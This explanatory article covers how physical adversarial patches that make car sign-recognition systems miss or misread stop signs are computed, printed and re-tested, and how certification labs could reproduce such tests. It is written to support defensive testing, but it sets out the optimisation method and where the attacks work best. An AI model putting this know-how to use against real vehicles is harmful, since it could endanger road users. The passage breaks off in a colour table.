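# Reproducibility of Physical Adversarial Attack Tests for Vehicle Certification

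## What a physical attack test has to reproduce

A physical adversarial attack makes a camera-based recognition system err by changing something in front of the camera. The best-known form is the adversarial patch, a pattern computed to cause such errors when it appears in the camera image. A patch stuck to a stop sign may lead a car's software to report a speed limit, or no sign at all. Digital attacks instead alter pixel values inside the computer. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reports that digital attacks have had most of the research attention because lighting, distance and the limits of cameras make physical attacks harder to carry out.

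A laboratory that wants to certify vehicles against adversarial patches faces the same difficulties. A second laboratory, using its own printer, lamps and staff, must be able to run the test and reach the same verdict on the same vehicle.

### How a patch is computed

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a banana on a table, and an image classifier reported "banana" with 97% confidence. They put a printed sticker on the table and the classifier reported "toaster" with 99%. The sticker's pixels came from an optimisation:

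$$p^{*} = \underset{p}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log P(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

Here *p* is the patch, *x* a background image, *l* a location in that image and *t* a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over random choices of *x*, *l* and *t*. The operator *A* pastes the transformed patch into the image, and *ŷ* is the label the attacker wants. A program starts from an arbitrary pattern, pastes it into a few randomly chosen images at random places and angles, and calculates how a small change to each patch pixel would affect the model's score for *ŷ*. It then shifts the pixels to raise that score, and repeats. To hide a sign, the attacker replaces the log-probability with a loss that grows as the model gets worse at recognising the true sign, and adjusts the same pixels to maximise it.

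The averaging in the formula is expectation over transformation, a method Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). A pattern tuned to one exact image tends to stop working when the camera moves, so they optimised over many simulated views. For their 3D-printed objects, the simulation varied the picture's brightness from half to twice the original, scaled each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3 to imitate printing error, and added camera noise. The classifier then labelled a printed turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and a printed baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100. Athalye and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantee outside the chosen range of transformations. Any test record should therefore include that range. Two laboratories that compute a patch from the same paper but simulate different lighting will produce different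 patches.

Working out how each pixel moves the score requires the model's internal weights. An attacker who has them can run a white-box attack. One who lacks them usually tries a transfer attack, computing the patch on an available model and using it against the other. Brown and colleagues tested this by training a patch on four classifiers and trying it on a fifth. It did far better than their control, an ordinary picture of a toaster. On another company's phone app, however, the printed patch had some effect only when it filled a large part of the picture. (The literature is untidy here. Guesmi and colleagues call transfer attacks "grey-box", a term that Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, keep for an attacker who knows a model's structure but not its parameters.)

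For vehicles, there is a large difference between transfer attacks and attacks computed on the car's own recognition model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published transfer attacks on four commercial car models and saw no effect in 28 of 30 combinations. Carmakers keep their recognition software closed by default, so a laboratory will run transfer attacks unless the manufacturer gives it access to the recognition model. A car that resists these attacks may still be fooled by a patch computed on its own model.

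### From file to verdict

Wei and colleagues divide a physical attack into four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor and attacking the model. A test laboratory needs a finer division because a different factor can change at each point in the process.

A patch for a stop sign begins as a master file, the digital image from which the laboratory prints, and its pixel dimensions, colour profile or scaling can change whenever someone opens and exports it. Two printers can produce visibly different colours from the same file. The substrate, meaning the paper, vinyl or sheeting under the ink, varies in whiteness, gloss and texture. Mounting the patch on the sign introduces differences in position, tilt and flatness. A patch can also become less effective between the file and the photographed sticker. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application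 in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) found that patches pasted in digitally cut the average confidence of two object detectors from 0.97 to 0.66, but the same patches cut it only to 0.90 as stickers from an industrial printer.

The finished object is the test article. The laboratory also needs a control article, which is an otherwise identical sign with no patch, or with a blank or random pattern of the same size.

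The light can also differ in direction, colour and illuminance (the amount falling on the sign, in lux). The camera receives the sign's luminance (the light the surface sends towards it, in candela per square metre), which depends on the lighting, the sign's gloss and the viewing angle. Focus, resolution, noise and exposure time can vary in the lens and sensor. Experiments in *Breaking the Illusion* (2024) showed that a patch lost its effect when the image became so bright that pixel values reached their maximum. The image signal processor, which turns raw sensor values into the image the model receives, applies white balance, contrast and sharpening, and a firmware update can change any of these.

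The model can vary in its weights, its input size and how the software crops the picture beforehand. Cropping can affect the result. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and the classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" in all their stationary photographs, which they had cropped by hand. With partly random crops, the average success rate fell to 70%.

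The model's output goes to a vehicle function, such as a dashboard display or automatic braking, which may filter or store it. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it, so a patch that hides the sign in most camera frames can still fail against the car. The last step is the verdict, and the rule for counting successes can vary. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack had its intended effect, but a trial may be a single frame or a whole run, such as one drive toward the sign, and the two give different rates.

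The system under test consists of the links from the lens to the vehicle function. These are part of the product, so the laboratory must test them unchanged and record their versions and settings. The laboratory is responsible for everything before the lens and for the counting rule at the end, and differences in these parts can lead two laboratories to different results for the same car.

Camera position matters as much as any of the equipment. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) printed patches for seven objects, including three traffic signs, and took about 305 photographs of each scene. The patches succeeded in 45.26% of photographs overall. From nearly straight ahead, the rate was 62.57% at under a metre and 24.70% beyond three metres. From more than 45 degrees to the side, it was 0.19% at under a metre but 66.89% between one and three metres, the highest rate for any position. Each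 group pools several objects, so part of that jump may come from which objects the photographs showed. Either way, the overall rate depends on the mix of positions, so a laboratory that took more of its pictures from a distance could print the same files, use the same camera and report a much lower rate.

### The first print-and-photograph test

Athalye and colleagues describe *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) as the first work on physical-world adversarial examples. Kurakin and colleagues changed every pixel of a photograph, rather than adding a patch as later tests did. They changed each pixel by at most 16 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, so that a person would see slight noise or nothing. They printed clean and altered pictures side by side on a Ricoh MP C5503 office printer at 600 dots per inch, letting the printer scale each page to fit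 the sheet. Then they photographed the pages by hand with a Nexus 5x phone in normal indoor light. Printed codes in the corners let a program straighten and crop each picture before an image classifier labelled it.

They treated printing, photographing and cropping as one black box and asked how many attacks it ruined. Their measure is the destruction rate:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{k} C(X^k, y^k)\,\overline{C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)}\;C(\phi(X^k_{adv}), y^k)}{\sum_{k} C(X^k, y^k)\,\overline{C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)}}$$

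*C* is 1 when the classifier gives picture *k* its true label *y* and 0 when it does not, and the bar swaps the two values. *φ* stands for printing the picture and photographing the print. The denominator counts the pictures that the classifier got right when clean and wrong when altered. The numerator counts how many of those it got right again after they were printed and photographed. A rate of 0 means that every attack still worked after this step, and a rate of 1 means that none did.

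Even with one printer, one phone and one kind of room, destruction rates varied widely between attacks. On randomly chosen pictures, a crude attack that changes the picture once had a destruction rate of 12.5% at 16 brightness steps. A more refined attack, which repeatedly adjusts the picture towards the least likely label, reached 90.3% at 4 steps. Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to the finer adjustments of the repeated methods, which printing and photography wipe out. They also tried using only pictures on which the digital attack had fooled the classifier with high confidence. For one repeated method, this raised the destruction rate from 40.4% to 60.0%, so digital success was a poor predictor of success on paper.

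The formula requires the classifier to recognise the clean file but not the clean print, which matters for certification. In one of the preselected sets, the classifier labelled every clean file correctly but only 81.8% of the photographed clean prints, so nearly a fifth failed without any attack. An altered picture that failed for the same reason would count as a surviving attack. Eykholt and colleagues fixed this a year later by counting a success only if the classifier recognised the clean sign from the same distance and angle.

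The 2016 figures are out of date. The classifier and phone are a decade old, and later attacks account for printing and camera effects when computing the pattern, which Kurakin and colleagues deliberately did not do. Researchers still use a similar set-up, however. *PhysPatch* (2025) describes patches against multimodal language models for driving, printed on an Epson L18050 and photographed with an Honor 80 phone in ten real scenes. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tests traffic-sign attacks on A4 paper, which is much smaller than real signs.

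### Repeatability, reproducibility and replication

Kurakin and colleagues deliberately did not control the lighting or camera angle, to see whether the attacks would survive ordinary variation. A certification test must either hold these conditions constant or measure how they vary, and metrology, the science of measurement, has a term for each case.

Repeatability is agreement between results obtained within a short time under what the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) calls a *repeatability condition of measurement*, with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. Reproducibility is agreement between results from different locations, operators and measuring systems following the same method. For reproducibility, JCGM also asks that a specification list what changed and what did not, as far as is practical. Both are forms of precision,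 the closeness of results to one another, so two laboratories can agree perfectly and both be wrong.

A test can easily be repeatable without being reproducible. Suppose laboratories in Graz and Nagoya test the same car using the same written method and print the patch from the same master file. Graz runs three sessions of 20 approaches, and the patch hides the sign in 17, 18 and 17 of them. Nagoya gets 6, 5 and 6. Each laboratory could call its test repeatable. But if a car fails when it misses the sign in more than half of its runs, this car will fail every session in Graz and pass every session in Nagoya, perhaps because one printer produces a deep red and the other a washed-out one.

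In the basic model of ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, a result is the sum *m* + *B* + *e*, where *m* is the general mean, *B* the bias of the particular laboratory and *e* the random error of the single measurement. More runs in Nagoya would average away *e* but would not change *B*. Only a comparison between laboratories can reveal *B*, so a paper from one research group cannot show that its test is reproducible, however many photographs it uses.

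Replication is another group's attempt to obtain a published result again. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves "reproducibility" for getting the same computed results from the same data and code. Readers of computing papers need some care with these words because ACM, the computing society, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). For a computational experiment, ACM's "Results Reproduced" badge now means that an independent group got the same result with the original author's files, so a patch paper could earn it without anyone printing a second patch.

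### One success or a stable verdict

A research demonstration aims to show that an attack is possible, so the attack has to work only once. The banana-and-toaster demonstration showed this for one classifier on one table. Much of the field still works this way. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes real-world assessment of patches as usually limited and qualitative. Eykholt and colleagues were already more systematic in 2017. They found no standard method, so they proposed fixed-position photographs followed by drive-by filming at up to 20 miles per hour. But they still aimed to show that road signs were vulnerable, and they did not control ambient light.

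A certification test has to pass or fail a product, with the same result if someone else runs it. The National Academies caution that an attempt at replication may not have a yes-or-no answer, and that a degree of agreement often describes the outcome better. A degree of agreement is not enough for a certifier, who has to decide whether the car passes.

Mistakes also favour different parties in the two kinds of test. Faded ink, a crooked patch or an overexposed image will usually weaken an attack. In a demonstration, such faults work against the researchers, so a success despite them is more convincing. In certification, the car passes when the attack fails, so the same faults help the manufacturer, and a laboratory with a poor printer may well pass more cars. A pass is therefore weak evidence that the car resists the attack unless the laboratory also shows that the same test article, under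 the same lamps and at the same distances, fools a model known to be vulnerable to it.

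## Rebuilding a published attack as a reference test

A published attack comes with a success rate that a laboratory can check its own version against. If the laboratory computed a new patch instead, it would not know how well the patch should work. The published rate applies to one model, one set of images and one way of printing and photographing, so the laboratory has to reproduce each of these in turn and keep evidence from every step. If a second laboratory gets a different result, the two can compare records to find the step where they differed.

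| Step | Evidence to keep |
|---|---|
| Obtain the code and the model's weights | Copies of both, the software versions, and the model's accuracy on clean images |
| Recover missing settings | Every setting with its value and its origin: the paper, the code, the original researchers or a guess |
| Reproduce the digital result | Success rates with the paper's own simulated views and with a different set |
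| Reproduce the physical result | Original photographs of the test and control articles, and what the attacked model reported for each |
| Freeze the master file | The file, its printed size, and the results another laboratory should expect from it |

A laboratory that cannot get the original model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has to train a replacement. A difference from the published success rate may then come from the new model rather than from a mistake in the attack. The laboratory tests the patch digitally before printing it because a printed patch can fail for many reasons. If the digital file fools the model but the printed patch does not, the laboratory can look for the fault in the print, the mounting, the light or the camera.

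### The Joint Research Centre's GRAPHITE rebuild

Hamon and Junklewitz went through most of these steps at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in their 2023 paper, *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to know how easily a security analyst could use an attack from the research literature. They chose the white-box version of GRAPHITE, an attack on traffic signs that Feng and colleagues published in 2022, partly because it came with code and documentation.

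GRAPHITE searches for a patch that is both effective and small. It starts by allowing changes anywhere on the picture of the sign and optimises the pattern over 100 simulated views. Once the pattern fools the classifier in at least 80% of them, the program removes the regions that contribute least and computes a new pattern for what remains. It repeats this until the attack fails, then keeps the last pattern that worked. Hamon and Junklewitz used the same data and model as the original paper, a small classifier trained on German traffic signs. They ran the attack on pairs of signs from ten classes, where each pair consisted of the true sign and the sign the attacker wants the classifier to report.

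The researchers rebuilding the attack wrote their own version of the program. The paper did not give the number of iterations, the step size or some of the values that control how the patch shrinks, and they found the defaults only in the published code. They also had to repair technical faults in that code. The average difference between their program's images and the original's was 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Using 10 simulated views instead of 100 raised the difference to 0.024. The images matched closely for some pairs of signs and much less closely for others.

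The success rates matched well at first. The published robustness, meaning the share of simulated views in which the attack worked, was 77.53%, and the rebuilt attack reached 75.37%. With no transformations it reached 68.44%. With a different set of transformations it fell to 54.97%, which Hamon and Junklewitz take as a sign that the attack may be overfitted to its default set. (Their paper leaves some doubt about what they changed. The text describes exchanging the transformations "during the attack", while a caption describes robustness calculated over a different set, so a reader cannot be sure whether the new views went into computing the patch, scoring it or both.)

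If they had stopped at 75.37%, they could have reported a successful replication and missed a loss of 20 percentage points. A laboratory should therefore run the digital test twice, first with the published transformations to check its program, then with different ones to measure how much the attack depends on them.

Hamon and Junklewitz also simulated particular faults. Most attacks of this kind allow for changes to the whole image, such as a different camera angle, but Hamon and Junklewitz argue that a test should also change the patch alone, since someone has to print it and stick it on by hand. They rotated the patch by 5 degrees and shifted its hue, and they changed the brightness, saturation and perspective of the whole image.

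| Simulated change | Average robustness |
|---|---|
| None of these | 0.70 |
| One change to the patch alone | 0.65 |
| Brightness or saturation, raised or lowered, one at a time | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| Perspective | 0.23 |
| All five kinds of change together | 0.07 to 0.18 |

The lowest value, 0.07, came from raising both brightness and saturation. Results also varied widely around the averages, with standard deviations from 0.17 to 0.37. Hamon and Junklewitz name the choice of sign and target as the main source of variance in their rebuilt attack. Two laboratories could therefore follow the same instructions, pick different pairs of signs and get very different rates.

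For the physical test, they used a real European stop sign indoors, where they had some control over distance, angle and artificial light. They printed the patches on ordinary white 80 g/m² A4 paper with a Canon ImageRunner Advance C5550i, placed them as accurately as they could, and photographed the sign with a camera they list as a Canon EOS 300. The attack was fairly robust to changes in lighting, but changes in distance or angle had a strong effect. In one pair of photographs, a small adjustment of the camera changed the outcome.

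Hamon and Junklewitz had expertise in both AI and security but limited time, and they concluded that they could not establish a stable way of producing patches that worked on the sign. The physical part of their study was a qualitative exploration, and the paper gives no success rate, lens, exposure or light level for it. The study is therefore good evidence that a published paper and its code were not enough to get a physical test running, but weak evidence about how well GRAPHITE could work for a laboratory with more time and better materials. They blame part of the trouble on poor documentation, since papers seldom describe how the researchers printed and mounted their patches.

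### The stop-sign dispute of 2017

The Joint Research Centre's rebuild used the same model with a new patch. In an earlier dispute, critics had done the reverse, testing someone else's altered signs on different models.

The central issue in the dispute was the difference between a classifier and a detector. A classifier gives a whole picture one label, while a detector draws a box around each object it finds in the picture and labels each one. A car needs a detector because its camera captures a street with a small sign somewhere in it.

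In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that changes in distance would defeat physical attacks. They altered photographs of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper with an imageRUNNER ADVANCE C5030 printer, and photographed the prints with a Logitech C922 Pro webcam from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, YOLO, a widely used detector, detected 65% of the clean prints but only 29% of those altered by a repeated-step attack. At 1.5 metres, it detected 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the altered ones.

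The effect had almost disappeared, but at that distance the detector also missed most of the clean signs, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. The attacks were also an older kind, computed for a single image without averaging over simulated distances. One attack on a classifier became stronger as the camera moved back, with the detection rate for altered prints falling from 70% to 23% of the rate for clean ones. Lu and colleagues suggest that each pattern works best at a particular distance.

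Soon afterwards, Eykholt and colleagues released their stop signs, altered with stickers and posters computed to remain effective at different distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from that work. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they found altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates because its authors thought the effect was too strong to need statistical tests.

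Lu and colleagues used the original footage, so only the model had changed, and differences in printing, light or camera could not explain the result. They attributed the difference to cropping. The close crops, which Eykholt and colleagues resized to 32 by 32 pixels, remove much of the effect of distance and slant. A detector has to find its own box, which is never quite accurate and includes some background, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box.

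That explanation is plausible, but their test could not confirm it. Eykholt and colleagues had computed the stickers on their own classifiers, and the detectors differed in weights as well as structure, so the stickers might have failed on another classifier too. Lu and colleagues wrote that detectors might not be immune, but that nobody had yet shown a physical attack that fooled one.

Eykholt and colleagues responded in a later version of their paper that attacks on detectors were outside its scope. The argument came up again in the comments on *Three Paper Thursday*, Shepherd's blog post about the papers. Shepherd had objected that Eykholt and colleagues changed both of their training datasets without saying how, and that this made the work hard to reproduce. Ivan Evtimov, who co-wrote the stop sign paper, answered that the team had released its attack code and trained models, that anyone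 could recreate the attacks without the training data, and that the team had never claimed to fool detectors. Shepherd replied that the paper had not mentioned the release.

Evtimov's answer is enough for a laboratory that wants to repeat the attack on the same classifiers, but it would not help one that needed to retrain them, for example to test whether the attack depends on a particular training run. The record for the first step should also say where the code came from, since a careful reader of the paper had missed it.

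By the end of 2017 the critics had fooled a detector themselves. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) used videos of a car approaching real stop signs to compute three patterns, each covering a whole sign. When they pasted the patterns into video frames, Faster R-CNN found 1 of 110 signs with the first pattern, 10 of 110 with the second and 1 of 40 with the third. When they printed the patterns, stuck them on a real sign and drove past with a camera, the detector found the sign in 65%, 43% and 37% of frames. Only the third pattern, which changed the sign's appearance most, made a large difference compared with a clean sign nearby, which the detector found 74% of the time.

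With the first pattern, the detector found the altered sign more often than the clean one (65% against 58%), probably because the altered sign was 30 inches across and the clean one 20. Without a control sign of the same size, testers cannot tell how much of the result comes from the pattern.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) extended their original method to attack detectors. They added simulated changes in the sign's position, size and perspective, and computed the pattern on YOLO v2. Stickers on a real stop sign kept YOLO v2 from detecting it in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign did so in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. The same poster fooled Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to compute the pattern, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors.

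Both sides were right about what they tested. The 2017 stickers fooled the classifiers but not the detectors, and a pattern computed for a detector could fool a detector. A laboratory that tested cars with the 2017 stickers would have passed nearly every car with an ordinary detector, no matter how vulnerable the car was to the 2018 version.

### Three attacks rebuilt without released code

Before testing their patches on production cars, Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce three published figures, one for each of three sign-hiding attacks. The 63.5% figure belongs to the 2018 sticker attack, which they call RP2. The other two belong to SIB, from a 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues, and FTE, from a 2022 paper by Jia and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had no released code for any of the three, so they worked from the papers and consulted the original researchers for each. The code that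 Evtimov mentioned was for the earlier attack on classifiers.

The table shows their results next to the published ones. "Own model" is the model the researchers used to compute the patch, and "other models" are models they did not use to compute it.

| Attack | Own model, published | Own model, rebuilt at the paper's distances | Own model, rebuilt over 0–30 m | Other models, published | Other models, rebuilt |
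|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 60.5% | 56.8% | 18.9% | 42.6% |
| SIB | 60.5% | 84.5% | 87.1% | 46.1% | 38.9% |
| FTE | 98.8% | 98.7% | 47.5% | 89.8% | 35.7% |

At the distances used in the papers, two of the three rebuilt attacks came within 3 points of the originals. The third, SIB, was 24 points stronger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the gaps came from differences in settings and in the real-world images used to compute the patches, and say that exact replication is impossible without the code. A stronger attack is fine for a demonstration, but in a certification test it is as bad as a weaker one, because a car that passed with the original patch might fail with the rebuilt one.

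At the original distances, the replicated FTE attack had a success rate of 98.7%, close to the published 98.8%. Over the full range from 0 to 30 metres, its success rate on the same kind of model was only 47.5%. It hid the sign in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres. Wang and colleagues describe the 0–30 metre rates as similar to those in the original papers, which is fair for RP2 but hard to reconcile with the FTE results. A laboratory that quoted the 98.7% figure without the distances would mislead its readers.

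The rates on other models differ even more. In the original papers, FTE transferred best and RP2 worst. In the rebuilt versions, tested on six research models, the order is reversed, although the three rates are now close together. This is not a strict replication, because the original papers used different target models. But a laboratory that chose the attack with the highest published transfer rate as its reference would have picked the one that transferred worst here.

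### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang and colleagues then computed new patches using two detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, and tested them on four production cars with stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs and one recognised both, which makes five pairings of car and sign. With three attacks and two detectors, the five pairings gave 30 combinations.

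The test drives took place on the empty roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, in light measured at 25,000 to 30,000 lux. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, too far for the car to detect it, and went at 5 mph, the speed limit there. Each combination got three runs, as did each clean sign. All the cars recognised the clean signs every time. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would have needed it.

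The attack worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and never worked for the other 28. Both successes were on the same car's recognition of stop signs, one with an RP2 patch computed on Faster R-CNN and the other with a SIB patch computed on YOLO v5. Neither carried over to the speed limit sign on that car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the original papers.

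These two averages measure different things. The original papers generally counted video frames in which a research model missed the sign. Wang and colleagues counted whole runs in which a car failed to display the sign, which is harder to achieve on the three cars that kept signs in memory. On the six research models, where Wang and colleagues counted frames, the rebuilt attacks averaged 39.1%. Most of the drop therefore came between the research models and the cars, where the target and the counting rule both changed.

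The number of runs is also small. An attack that works occasionally, or even quite often, could still fail three times out of three. Wang and colleagues explain that three runs for each sign took more than two hours per car, and that 30 runs would have taken over ten hours, during which the daylight would have changed completely.

When a car reads an attacked sign correctly, there are two possible explanations. The laboratory may have rebuilt the attack badly, in which case the patch would not work on any model, including the one it came from. This is a failure to replicate. Or the patch may work as published on its original model but have no effect on the car. This is a failure to transfer, and it is the only one of the two that provides evidence about the car.

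To distinguish a faulty rebuild from an attack that does not transfer, the laboratory should also try the test article, under the same conditions, on the model used to generate the patch. If that model reads the sign correctly, the laboratory should repair its attack before testing any cars. If the model misses the sign but the car does not, the attack has failed to transfer.

Wang and colleagues did much of this, but not for every patch. They closely matched the published rates using patches computed on the models in the original papers (YOLO v2 for RP2, YOLO v3 for SIB and YOLO v5 for FTE). Most of the patches they showed to the cars were computed on a different model. The matches show that the team could build these attacks well, which makes failure to transfer the likelier explanation for the 28 combinations, although they do not show that each patch worked on its own model that afternoon.

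FTE's original paper reported success against one production car, which it did not name. Wang and colleagues found no effect in any of their ten FTE combinations, but this does not refute the earlier result, because they did not know which car it was. Their own car results are also anonymous. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they list five models, of which they tested four, but do not say which results belong to which model, so another laboratory that bought all five would not know which one should miss the stop sign.

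### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers often re-test older attacks for comparison with a new one. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for attacks that make a detector see a stop sign where there is none. Two of the researchers were also on the team that tested the cars. The group got SIB's original patch from its creators, so they did not have to rebuild it. They pasted it into 1,000 background scenes at random sizes and angles and ran eight detectors. The patch worked in 98.6% of cases on YOLO v3, the model on which it had been computed, and in 0.5% to 20.4% of cases on the other seven.

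This comparison used the authors' own patch and involved no printing or photography, so it is a clear case of an attack that replicates but does not transfer.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) physically compares its own patch with several competitors' patches. The researchers printed the patches on A4 paper, fixed each to a pedestrian's chest and filmed from inside a vehicle with an iPhone 15 Pro. With a blank sheet as a control, the detector still found the person at a confidence above 0.9. The researchers' own patch hid the pedestrian for longest. Such a test can rank attacks under one set of conditions, but it cannot confirm the competitors' published rates, which were measured under other conditions. The researchers also had an interest in their own patch doing well.

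Public attack libraries solve part of the problem of missing code. Biton and colleagues ran two published attacks from such a library at its default settings. The digital attacks worked straight away, so the library was enough for the first three steps, but the patches lost most of their effect at the physical step, when they were printed. Biton and colleagues attribute this to both the printed colours and the small changes between camera frames, which do not occur with a fixed digital image.

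*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) is a good model for reporting a physical failure. The study tested printed roof decals meant to hide vehicles from drones and found no effect. It then reported the highest success rate that the data still allowed, 13.3%, rather than concluding that the attack does not work when printed. The rate in simulation was 12.1%, so the printed decals could have worked as well as the simulated ones without the experiment detecting it.

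### What other groups have and have not repeated

The best-replicated part of a published result is the attack's digital success against the model it was designed to fool. The Joint Research Centre came within about 2 percentage points of GRAPHITE's digital success rate, and SIB's original patch worked almost every time when Ma and colleagues pasted it into new scenes. The GRAPHITE rebuild also showed that such agreement can depend on using the same simulated views.

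Some evidence also suggests that physical success can be reproduced on the same kind of model. Wang and colleagues closely matched two published rates and exceeded a third, with help from the original researchers. Without such help, the Joint Research Centre could not get its physical test to work reliably. Two cases are too few to show how much the help mattered, but a laboratory would be unwise to plan a rebuild without it.

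The high transfer rates changed a great deal when Wang and colleagues used other research models, and almost disappeared on the cars. However, the two successes on one car show that a patch made using a research model can fool a production system, so a certifier cannot dismiss transfer attacks altogether.

None of these studies had two laboratories print the same master file and test it on the same system. Wang and colleagues computed new patches, Ma and colleagues used an old one on screen, and Lu and colleagues worked from existing video. The studies' agreement or disagreement with the original papers is therefore weak evidence of whether two laboratories with the same file would reach the same verdict on a car.

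### Freezing and sharing the reference attack

Once its attack works, a laboratory has to decide whether to send other laboratories the code and settings or the finished pattern. The rebuilds strongly support sending the pattern. Working carefully from the same code and settings, the Joint Research Centre produced slightly different pixels, and Wang and colleagues produced a version of SIB that was 24 points stronger. If each laboratory computed its own pattern, differences of this size would mix with differences in printing, light and cameras.

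The following rules would let a second laboratory start from the same place:

- Save the master file in a format that loses no image data, with its colour profile, its printed size in millimetres and a drawing of its position on the sign. Publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters a single pixel.
- Keep the recipe as well, including the weights, the range of simulated views and the random seed, the number that fixes the program's random choices. Shrestha and colleagues archive the configuration, seed and optimisation history of each run, and compute each patch with three seeds to find out how much chance affects the result.
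- Supply a set of digital test images with the output that the original model gives for each. The second laboratory can run these first and find out whether its copy of the model behaves in the same way.
- Send a printed test article and a control article along with the file. If the first laboratory's print fools the model in the second laboratory and the second laboratory's own print does not, the fault lies in printing or mounting.
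- Give every changed file a new version number, even when the change is only a new colour profile, and test the old and new versions side by side before comparing their results.

Unlike a recipe, a frozen file lets a manufacturer train its recognition model on the exact pattern once it is public, and the car will then pass without being any safer against other patches. The laboratory could compute several patches from one recipe with different seeds, release some for practice and keep the rest for the actual tests. It would first have to measure each patch's strength on the reference model, because patches from the same recipe can differ in strength, and a weaker patch would make the test easier.

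Biton and colleagues propose computing the patch on the spot as another way around the physical step. They project a pattern onto the object, photograph it, adjust the pixels and repeat until the attack works. This accounts for the real light and camera from the start, and could help a laboratory find out how vulnerable a system is under one set of conditions. It would be awkward as a reference attack, because each laboratory would end up with a pattern fitted to its own room.

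## Making and checking the printed test article

Two laboratories can print different patches from the same master file. The file stores a red, green and blue value for each pixel, which the printer has to convert to ink. Ink cannot produce some of the colours those values describe.

### Why the print differs from the file

A screen makes colours by emitting light, and a pure blue pixel emits only blue. A printer makes colours by putting inks on white paper, and each ink absorbs part of the light that falls on it. Printers make blue by laying cyan over magenta. Because real inks are imperfect, the overlap absorbs some of the blue light and reflects a little red and green, so the printed blue is darker and greyer than the screen's.

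A printer's gamut, the range of colours it can produce, depends on the paper as well as the ink. Dry Creek Photo, a printer-profiling service, explains that matte paper scatters some light towards the viewer from every angle, which lightens the darkest black and narrows the range of the print.

A colour profile is a file describing the colours that one printer produces on one material with particular settings. Colour-management software uses the profile to choose the amounts of ink, and a rule called the rendering intent to handle colours outside the printer's gamut. Under the "relative colorimetric" intent, the software keeps the printable colours and moves the others to the edge of the gamut. Under the "perceptual" intent, it compresses the whole range so that neighbouring colours stay distinct, which usually changes the printable colours too. Changing the intent can therefore produce a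 different test article from the same file on the same printer. Even with fixed settings, a new lot of ink or paper, a worn print head or a humid room can shift the colours.

Shrestha and colleagues measured the loss for their own printer by printing a chart of 216 colours, scanning it and comparing each result with the requested colour. The median colour difference was 14.4 on the Delta E 2000 formula, and 5% of the colours were off by more than about 25. A careful observer can see a difference of about 1, and design software from X-Rite, a maker of colour-measuring instruments, greys out any colour more than 4 units outside the chosen printer's gamut. Average chroma, a measure of how far a colour is from grey, fell by 46%. They used a scanner rather than a spectrophotometer, so their figures include the scanner's own colour errors.

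### The non-printability score

Researchers often try to avoid unprintable colours while computing the patch. The usual tool is the non-printability score, which Sharif and colleagues introduced in 2016 for printed spectacle frames that fooled face recognition. A common version is:

$$\text{NPS} = \sum_{i} \min_{c \in C} \lVert p_i - c \rVert$$

Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the colour of pixel *i*, and *C* is a palette of printable colours. For each pixel, the program finds the nearest palette colour and adds the distance to the total. (The original version multiplies the distances to all the palette colours instead of taking the smallest.) The optimiser tries to keep this total low while making the attack strong.

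Take one pure blue pixel, with red, green and blue values of 0, 0 and 1, and an invented palette of four printed colours:

| Palette colour | Red, green, blue | Distance from the pixel |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.95, 0.95, 0.93 | 1.35 |
| Red | 0.75, 0.15, 0.18 | 1.12 |
| Black | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.91 |
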